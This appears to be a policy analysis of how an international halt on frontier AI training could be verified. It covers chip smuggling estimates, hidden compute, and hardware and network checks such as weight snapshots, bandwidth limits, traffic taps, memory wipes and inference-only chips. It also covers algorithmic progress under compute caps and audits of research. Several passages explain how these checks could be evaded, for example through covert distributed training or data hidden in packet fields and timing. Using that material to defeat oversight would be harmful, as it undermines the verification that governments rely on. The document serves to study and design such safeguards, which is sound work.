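The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the extent of smuggling shows how well a government can control where chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

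They reached this figure in two ways. The first starts with court cases and press investigations about chips that disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, American prosecutors allege that people working for the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at its sites. Some or all of the missing 50,000 may never have gone to China.

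The researchers then had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. Their median guess is 25%, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%. The estimated total depends heavily on this guess. If 200,000 chips from the known cases really arrived, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 800,000 at 25%, and 2 million at 10%.

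The second method uses the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number each sells, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Other estimates are similar, but they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI, which borrowed part of the think tank's method, has a median of 169,000 for the same year. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

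Sellers told reporters that restricted chips were easy to get. According to CNAS, they used shell companies abroad and false labels on shipments. But this trade leaves traces. Court records described by Fortune (2026) include messages in which one alleged smuggler told another to remove every mention of China from an advertisement for buyers. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that Chinese procurement contracts showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in just over six months. So outsiders can sometimes find even very small purchases if the buyer publishes the paperwork.

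A treaty with inspectors in factories and data centres ought to detect smuggled chips much better than American export controls have. American officials had no continuous record of where chips went after a sale, and China did not help them enforce the rules. But the known smugglers were mostly traders who had to advertise for customers, which made them easier to find. A government hiding chips for its own use would not need a market, so journalists would lose the evidence they now get from dealers.

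Investigators also found much of the evidence only after the chips had been shipped. Epoch AI points out that detecting shipments is easier than intercepting them, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier ones. Under a halt, investigators would then have to recover the chips, and they might have a name and an invoice without knowing where the chips are.

### How many chips would stay hidden

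MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its draft treaty. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that when a deal starts, China could have between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof of cheating. This assumes that the United States carries out Plan A competently and that China, equally competently, begins diverting chips a year before the deal.

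| Source of the figure | What it measures | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's team | Unmonitored chips under its treaty | 10,000–500,000 | About 0.05–2.3% of the stock at the end of 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | Chips China could secretly divert before Plan A starts | 200,000–2.8 million, if the world has 200 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Chips that public sources might still not account for | Around a million chips | About 5% |
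| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million | About 3% at the median |

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly nine times the stock at the end of 2025, so even a small hidden share would be a lot of chips. At one point, the team's median estimate of the number hidden was about 1.5 million, although a team member said this did not yet account for the chance that the Americans would detect some of them. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has 500,000.

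Astral Codex Ten reports the project's figure as 98.5% of existing chips found, which means governments would miss 1.5%. That is slightly more than the top of the project's range for China, so 98.5% is better read as close to the project's cautious estimate than as its best guess.

MIRI's guess looks optimistic because its upper limit of 500,000 is lower than Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips that smugglers had already taken into China. The guess could still be right if the Chinese government cooperated, because companies have little reason to hide the chips from Chinese authorities, who could order them to register the chips. But if Beijing wanted a reserve for a covert project, smuggled chips would be a good first source, since American sales records would show them in Malaysia or Singapore.

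Delay would make all these estimates worse. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, and one per cent of a stock of 200 million would be 2 million. Verifiers who missed the same share of chips would therefore miss about nine times as many.

How a government divided its hidden chips would determine which method was most likely to find them. Five sites with 100,000 chips each would be at serious risk of being found by satellites and informants. Five hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would look like ordinary buildings, but if ten people worked at each, 5,000 people would know something about the project. The government would also have to get the sites to train one model together, or settle for work that a single small site could do.

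## Checking that known data centres are not training new models

Most AI chips are in data centres that inspectors could find fairly easily, and most proposals for a halt would let these chips keep running existing models. Inspectors would have to tell whether the chips were answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The same hardware can do both, and the two look much alike from outside the building. Chip-use verification is the general name for ways of telling them apart.

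### Snapshots of the weights

The idea goes back to a scheme that Shavit (2023) set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from DeepMind. Training keeps changing a model's weights, which is another word for its parameters. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights and always has the latest version. Shavit's scheme uses those weights as a fingerprint of the run:

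1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and saves a copy of the weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from the data, which would come out differently if anyone altered the data.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns them. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.
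4. For each hash, the developer has to name the training run that the snapshot came from. The two sides then test whether that run really would have produced those weights.

Snapshots must be taken at random times because the owner could otherwise swap in the weights of a permitted model just before each one. One chip's share of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so it would probably be very hard to invent a different training run that produced exactly the same numbers. A developer who trained a forbidden model would have to declare it or leave some snapshots unexplained.

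Inspectors need to catch only one chip from each forbidden run. In a simplified form of Shavit's formula, the number of chips they have to check in each period is

s = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

where p is the chance of detection they want, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from the run.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft. This takes about 386 chips running at full speed for 30 days. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the 386 will have at least one, so q is about 0.37%. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of detection must then check about 630 chips a month, or 7,600 a year. They would have that chance only for runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from the first 10^24 FLOP doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule.

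The world had about 20 million advanced AI chips at the end of 2025. If they were all H100s, checking them to the same standard would take roughly 1.5 million inspections a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could do at least 1,000 a year, so the job would need up to 1,500 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP would take only about 150 inspectors, but enforcing a limit of 10^22, above which MIRI's draft requires approval, would take 150,000. Random inspections are therefore a good way to catch giant training runs but not small ones.

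Shavit acknowledged several unsolved problems. Rerunning a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computation as the original, and the result might not match exactly because of small differences between chips. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there was no simple way to tell which ones should be saving snapshots, so Shavit would have exempted some chips until someone found one. Many chips already in use lacked the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited private access to a chip can usually defeat such features, so inspectors would look for physical damage.

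Nvidia has used similar built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its chips, but the mechanism has never had to work against a government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of building monitoring or enforcement into hardware, and found that policy proposals often rely on mechanisms whose engineering hardly anyone has examined.

### Work that nobody declared

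A matching snapshot confirms what one chip was doing at one moment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, divides verification into three parts. Verifiers have to confirm that the declared uses of chips are genuine and within the rules, that known data centres are doing no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Verifiers would have to use satellites, informants and chip counts to look for hidden data centres, but the other two parts concern chips that inspectors can visit.

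A company could truthfully declare its legal work and still have chips left for undeclared work. Suppose the declared work accounts for 90% of what its 100,000 H100s did last week. The remaining 10,000 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Checking the declarations, however carefully, would not reveal this, so inspectors also need some measure of the total work the chips did.

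Electricity use is one such measure. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the data centre's power, estimating the total amount of computing from the readings, and comparing the estimate with the declarations. This requires a good model of how much power each kind of work should use, which nobody has yet.

Power use may also reveal training, because the chips in a training run work in step and their demand for power tends to rise and fall at a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how well a verifier with an external meter could recognise that rhythm if the operator tried to hide it. The tests used simulated data because the researchers had no real measurements, and other kinds of work can produce a similar pattern. A meter would be cheap and would expose few secrets, but for now an unusual reading would justify asking questions without proving a violation.

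Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

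### Switching the chips off

The simplest way to show that a chip isn't training anything is to turn it off, and MIRI's draft would require this for any chip that nobody can verify. *Article VII* of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, has the same rule and provides for continued checks that the chips stay off, for example by on-site inspectors.

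Switching the chips off requires no new technology and exposes almost no secrets, because idle chips run no computations to inspect. Barnett notes that the main cost is the lost income from running existing models. Owners could also switch the chips back on within hours if the agreement collapsed.

A more selective version would build the switch into future chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security circuits spread throughout a chip that stop it working without regular authorisation. Each circuit generates a random number, the authority signs it with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature before allowing more work. In the paper's example, each circuit needs a new licence twice a day. If an owner expelled the inspectors, the chips would soon stop working.

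The switch would do more to enforce an agreement than to verify one, because it wouldn't show what a licensed chip was doing. Whoever held the key would also have power over other countries' data centres. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such a device. Chips already in service don't have the necessary circuits, and replacing them would take years.

### Slowing the traffic between racks

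Bandwidth limits on each rack of chips in a data centre would leave the chips running but make it hard for the racks to train a large model together. During an ordinary training run, the racks constantly exchange enormous updates to the model's weights. When customers use a finished model, each rack mostly receives questions and sends back answers, which are tiny by comparison.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would remove the fast network that racks use to exchange updates. It would also limit the slower network that carries questions and answers, because that network would otherwise still be fast enough for training.

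Suppose each rack may send no more than 10 megabytes per second, and someone tries to train a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a full update is 10^12 bytes, so sending it takes

10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

If the same run would normally make an update every ten seconds, the limit makes it 10,000 times slower. Chatbot customers might hardly notice the limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) explains that a chatbot typically sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each. At that size, 10 megabytes per second is enough for 50,000 tokens per second from a single rack.

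The limit would inconvenience services that generate video or handle other large files. Inspectors would have to check the cables and the settings of the network equipment, and make sure that nobody had added an extra cable or a radio link. They would not have to see the data, so the limit would reveal very little to a foreign government. The network equipment is ordinary, but nobody has shown that the limit would work against a state trying to evade it.

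### Recording the traffic and rerunning samples

Verifiers could use a recording system to check what the chips were doing. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes one designed on the assumption that the data centre's owner wants to cheat and the verifier wants to steal the owner's models.

Inspectors would first divide the data centre into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips and make sure that all communication in or out of each group passed through a recording device, or network tap. The tap would calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only these to the verifier. The owner would receive an identical copy of the tap's output and could recalculate the hashes to check that the tap sent nothing else. The owner would also store the traffic itself and list what it contained, such as a customer's question and the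 model's answer.

The verifier could later pick any hash at random and demand an explanation. The owner would put the corresponding data into a small, isolated group of computers inside the data centre. At least three sets of computers, made by different suppliers, would examine it. The owner would trust one set, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each would run the declared model on the recorded question and check whether it gave the recorded answer. Only a short verdict could leave this group, and only if all the computers agreed on it.

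The owner would fail the check if it couldn't produce the data or if the data didn't match the hash. An answer that came out differently would be harder to interpret, because the owner might have lied about the model or a technical fault might have changed the result. Even a stray cosmic ray can change a bit in memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but that a cheater could pass off cheating as a fault if the verifier ignored faults. The two governments would need to agree on a procedure for investigating.

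The computers can also disagree simply because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Cankaya cites a system called Verde, which gets identical results from several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the calculations and using more precise arithmetic. This has been easier for models answering questions than for models being trained, which is one reason to begin with a complete ban on large-scale training at most sites.

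Sampling keeps the cost down. If verifiers rerun 0.1% of computations at random, each forbidden one has a 99.9% chance of escaping. The chance that 5,000 of them all escape is

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%.

With 500 forbidden computations, the chance of going undetected is 61%, so a small violation would probably succeed, but training a frontier model takes vastly more than 5,000 computations. The number of checks also doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

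All of this depends on the tap capturing all the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device at the edge of the data centre that would also remove places where data could be hidden in network traffic, such as unused fields in the labels on each packet and tiny variations in timing. The device would make it difficult to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, though they acknowledge that it would not directly prevent the work itself.

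Cankaya thinks the whole system must cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million. They are targets, not measured costs. The owner's secrets would be most at risk in the isolated room, where the verifier's computers would handle real models and customers' private data. Those computers might leak information through a pattern of deliberate faults, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

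Using separate computers avoids having to build one that both governments trust. Nuclear experts spent three decades trying to make trusted electronics for arms control and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

Many of the components for Cankaya's system are already on the market. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the full system and tested it against attacks, and researchers don't know exactly what traffic goes in and out of an AI data centre, so they can't be sure how much of it the owner could explain. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration of the edge device in a few months.

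### Wiping the memory

A model in training has to keep its changed weights somewhere. If verifiers could regularly erase everything in a rack and allow the owner to reload only an approved model, any training progress stored there would be lost.

To prove that the memory is empty, verifiers would fill it with incompressible random data. They would then ask for randomly chosen pieces and time the replies. An owner who had kept something else in the memory would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take measurably longer.

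Wiping works best together with a bandwidth limit. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack can send 432 gigabytes in 12 hours, less than half of a full update to the trillion-parameter model. If verifiers wiped the rack every 12 hours, they would erase the update before the rack could finish sending it.

The verifier would see only its own random data, so the secrets would be safe. The main drawback is idle time. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes. Half an hour twice a day comes to about 4% of the chips' time. Cankaya estimates that filling disks would take hours, so it would be sensible to keep them out of the racks. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

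### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre's owner could use one to prove that a particular approved model produced a particular answer, while keeping the model's weights and possibly the answer secret. The verifier could check the proof on its own computer, so nobody would need the isolated room that Cankaya proposes.

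These methods need a lot of computing. Shavit rejected them in 2023 because they were far too inefficient for the largest training runs, and Cankaya still treats them as a replacement to adopt if they mature. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that larger models and longer inputs make the calculation behind a proof bigger, until it no longer fits on one device. The paper also notes that some of the work might need doing only once, because a finished model's weights stay the same from one request to the next.

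Sampling helps here too, but only up to a point. If a proof takes a million times as much computing as the work it proves, and the owner can spare 0.1% of its chips for proofs, the owner can prove one computation in a billion. A cheater who ran a billion forbidden computations would then have a 37% chance of escaping every check. This might not matter much if each computation produced a single token of text, but it would matter a great deal if each were a substantial step in training a model, so verifiers would also have to limit the size of a computation.

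### Chips that can only run finished models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published the plan, which they call a "hardwired pause", to stop making chips that can train AI models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but leave out or restrict operations that training needs. To last the full ten years, the pause would need both the United States and China.

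Inspectors would no longer have to monitor every chip, because most chips would be too slow for forbidden work. Members of the group write in Mint that governments would phase out the old chips once there were enough new ones, so that nobody could use the old ones to restart the race. A few internationally supervised sites could keep training-capable chips for declared scientific work.

The strictest kind of inference-only chip has one model's weights built into its circuits. The start-up Taalas already makes one, the HC1, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and uses about 200 watts. It has some ordinary memory for small adjustments to the model, so its behaviour isn't completely fixed.

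A model with a trillion parameters is 125 times as large as the one in the HC1. Nobody has yet announced a chip of this kind for a frontier model, partly because companies replace their best models so often that the chip would soon be out of date. A pause would remove this problem and so help create a market for the chips it needs.

*Exstill* (2026) describes a more flexible design, a chip that fixes a small model's architecture (the sequence of calculations it performs) but lets the owner load new weights. Such a chip might be useless for training but still run a model trained in secret elsewhere. That would be acceptable only if the agreement banned training new models but not using them.

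An inference-only chip would expose little about its owner's work, but a company whose weights were built into the circuits would have to trust the factory, and perhaps every customer, not to extract them. Verifiers would worry about whether the factory made the chip as designed. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available techniques, concludes that none is good enough alone, and recommends combining several.

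The main cost would be replacing millions of expensive chips. Until they were replaced, governments would have to use the other methods in this section on the existing chips, and Fithian told Nautilus that those methods would take some time to become really reliable. Fithian is still fairly optimistic, because a cheat would need so many chips for so long. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra.

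This is a strong argument about today's training methods, but it is weaker over ten years. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in a decade, and a run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about two. A hardwired pause would probably slow this decline by making experiments harder, but chips alone couldn't sustain the pause for ten years unless the decline slowed a lot.

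### When training looks like inference

Nearly all these checks assume that training involves a lot of communication between chips and that inference does not. Researchers are already weakening that assumption, for legitimate reasons, by developing low-communication training. It lets groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange smaller updates, which is useful to anyone whose chips are in several places. Each tenfold reduction in the data exchanged would cut the 28 hours in the earlier example by a factor of ten.

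It is unclear how far this kind of training can scale. The models that developers have publicly trained this way are much smaller than frontier models, and a method that works for 20 groups of chips may not work for thousands. Even if a bandwidth limit didn't stop training, it could still make it much slower and more expensive. Verifiers would have to review the limit regularly, as they would a compute threshold.

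*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that low-communication methods can spread a training run over so many sites or countries that the computing and network traffic at each site look like ordinary business use. Checks at a single data centre would then reveal only a fragment of the run. These methods would also make it more practical for a covert project to split its chips among hundreds of buildings.

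Reinforcement learning poses a different problem because most of the computing can be inference. The model attempts practice tasks, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. A verifier might correctly establish that a data centre only ran an approved model, and still not know whether someone was using the model's answers to train a new one.

To find out, verifiers would have to look at what the model was producing and where the results went. Cankaya therefore wants the records to identify every computation, so that software inside the isolated room can examine the questions and answers. Scher suggests logging the data developers use for any permitted training, checking whether it breaks the rules, and reviewing their code for new methods. Both proposals intrude more on users and companies than a limit on cables does. Scher also points out that running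 a model takes relatively few chips, so this kind of check gives high confidence only if verifiers monitor almost all the relevant clusters.

Bandwidth limits would help somewhat even here, since a model's answers have to leave the rack before anyone can train on them. But a limit high enough to serve millions of customers would also let out a lot of text.

### Inspectors in the laboratory

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for any of these devices. It proposes that the US and China station inspectors inside each other's frontier AI companies, with broad access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages and work logs.

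| Method | What it can show | Main cost | Secrets at risk | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Which run a chip took part in | Inspectors and short interruptions | Few, if both sides can test transcripts privately | Proposed; key tests unsolved |
| Switching off | Chips are idle | All the income from using them | Almost none | Available |
| Bandwidth limits | Racks can't exchange large updates quickly | Worse service for video and large files | Almost none | Ordinary equipment, unproven against a state |
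| Recording and rerunning | Sampled work matches the declarations | Target of 1–10% of hardware cost | Models and users' data, if the isolated computers leak | Components exist; full system unbuilt |
| Memory wipes | Nothing unapproved remains in memory | Idle time | Almost none | Early experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | An approved model produced an answer | Very large amounts of computing | Very few | Too expensive for routine use |
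| Inference-only chips | Hardware is impractical for training | Replacing existing chips | Few, unless someone extracts built-in weights | One small-model chip exists |
| Inspectors in laboratories | What the staff are working on | Loss of commercial secrecy | Almost everything | Available, if governments agree |

Resident inspectors would be particularly good at noticing reinforcement learning, because they could ask staff what the model's answers were used for. They would be less useful at a cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers, because the staff may not know what the chips are doing. Bandwidth limits and meters would cover more of those chips with fewer people.

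Inspectors with enough access to be effective could also learn nearly everything a rival knows about building AI. Two governments frightened enough to halt research might accept this at commercial laboratories, but probably not at military ones. The only check available today that would expose almost none of a military laboratory's secrets is switching off its chips.

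## Research that needs few chips

Inspectors who controlled every large data centre could still miss someone working on a better way to train models. This work needs skilled people and perhaps only a handful of chips, and each success lets a smaller cluster do what used to take a bigger one. A halt that covered only compute would therefore weaken over time. How quickly it weakened would depend on how fast training methods improved and whether they could keep improving without large experiments.

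### How better methods save compute

Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training to reach a certain score on a test, and a new method reaches the same score with 10^24. The method has a compute-efficiency gain of 10. A developer can use it to build the same model with a tenth of the compute, or a better model with the same chips. Researchers usually call such gains algorithmic progress, although some of them come from better training data.

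The widely used estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which studied 231 models and found that it had halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how it averages the results.

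MIRI's figures describe how quickly developers match a capability that someone else already has. These developers can copy the leader's methods and sometimes train on its models' output. The figures are therefore more relevant to a covert project trying to match today's models than to one trying to surpass them.

The best current estimate is probably in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review of the earlier studies. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses that the saving in training compute is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. The range is wide because companies rarely disclose their training compute and there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone gives an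 implausible saving of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

If a law sets a limit of T FLOP and methods improve by a factor of r each year, then after t years a legal training run can produce a model that would take

E = T × r^t

The table uses the limit of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty. The last column shows how long it would take for a training run within that limit to match a model that needs 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, the level at which *A Narrow Path* would ban training.

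| Yearly saving | What a legal run matches after three years | Time to match 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 10^27 FLOP | 3 years |
| 50-fold | 1.25 × 10^29 FLOP | 1.8 years |

Governments could keep lowering the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using tests of models' abilities to set it. But Barnett thinks controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

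These rates all come from a period of rapid growth in computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A halt would stop that growth, and researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress would stop with it.

### Discoveries made on a few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or in the earlier models these built on. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to add up the compute for all the models its researchers had trained and work out the combined speed of their chips.

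Half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have left about half, and the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft would have left about two-thirds. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine whose eight older chips had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

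Nine of the 36 needed almost no training, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers only had to check that they worked. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He counted only published experiments, so he left out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirmed the ideas in larger models. Researchers therefore used more compute than his figures show. But they had no reason to economise on compute, and under a cap they could have run smaller experiments or used their chips for longer.

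The compute used in these experiments also grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and strict caps might then slow progress. But researchers may have used more chips simply because they had more.

His count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. If the few innovations that matter most need large clusters, a cap could block much more progress than the count suggests.

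### Gains that appear only at large scale

Earlier work had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where those gains had come from. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. All the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, together made small models only 7.9 times as efficient.

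Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the lower end of the range and 29 times at the upper end. If the trend continued up to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the transformer would be about 350 times as efficient. Developers made training another 3.7 times as efficient by changing how they divided compute between model size and data. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

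A few people with a few chips discovered the transformer, but developers with more compute gained more from it. A hidden group that found something equally important during a halt might likewise get only part of the gain from a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which it could do with 16 H100s. To get the rest, it would need a large cluster, which would be much more likely to expose it.

Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, based partly on models that were too small. Developers who followed it built models that were too big for their data, until DeepMind corrected the rule with its Chinchilla model in 2022. The corrected rule makes little difference at small scale, so a group with a few chips would have had trouble noticing the mistake. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pre-training of GPT-4.5,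 as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

But the transformer's eightfold advantage in small models would have been hard to overlook, so a hidden group might still find some important ideas while missing others.

The 350-fold estimate is uncertain. The experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to runs about 100,000 times as large. They also did not test better data or the reinforcement learning that has driven much recent progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for their finding: researchers developed methods suited to large models because their employers were building ever larger ones. If a halt made large runs impossible, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help small runs.

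### Progress without larger training runs

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much small training runs had improved. They combined published model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about half an hour. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, much slower than the estimates for large models.

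At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 15 years to match today's 10^27. A hidden group might be slower, because the small models in this experiment benefited from the whole industry's work, including that of laboratories with enormous clusters. However, the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Researchers have estimated that early reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests.

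DeepSeek-V3, often cited as proof that clever methods can replace chips, still needed many more chips than a small group could easily hide. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's 2.8 million hours of chip time with the 30.8 million that Meta used for a model that performed no better, and concludes that controls on hardware can't completely stop progress. But a group with 16 chips would need 20 years to supply 2.8 million hours.

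A halt on large runs would probably slow algorithmic progress to well below tenfold a year, but probably wouldn't stop it. A halt meant to last more than a few years therefore probably needs some restrictions on research too. Barnett thinks governments would need them for any halt longer than a few months.

### Checking research as well as chips

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, 12 at organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors, and five at known chips. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher doesn't say exactly which research governments should ban.

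Existing AI companies would be the easiest organisations to check. Auditors could work in their offices full time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations to the auditors, which would protect the company's other secrets. The auditors would still have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI system. Companies could also register research plans in advance, and several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was going on. These statements would be easy to collect, but they would not stop a company determined to lie.

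Inspectors could use the list of approved training techniques in MIRI's draft to catch violations that began elsewhere. Suppose a covert group discovers a better method on its own few chips and then wants to try it on a large, legal cluster. Inspectors would see the unfamiliar method in the code and could ask where it came from. If the biggest gains appear only at scale, this check would make a small group's discoveries much less useful. It would not constrain a government with its own large, hidden cluster.

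Officials would check work in sensitive fields for forbidden content before researchers could publish it. This has precedents in American law. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, and a 1951 law lets the government block publication of patent applications that threaten national security. AI researchers would have to change their habits considerably, because they often share code publicly while still working on it.

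Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country in the room. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests polygraph tests as an extra check, but scientists have not shown that these reliably screen people.

| Method | Known companies | Secret state projects | Lone researchers |
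|---|---|---|---|
| Resident auditors | Strong, if they can go everywhere | No use, since nobody will admit them | No use outside declared workplaces |
| Automated code review | Strong, if it covers all the code | Little use | Little use on private computers |
| List of approved techniques | Strong on monitored chips | Stops the project from borrowing legal clusters | Makes it hard to test ideas at scale |
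| Interviews | Useful | May reveal recruitment, unless the state coaches or hides its experts | Useful for people the inspectors already know about |
| Review before publication | Useful | No use | Works only on those who submit their papers |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Useful as a backup | The best methods available | Weak against someone who works alone |

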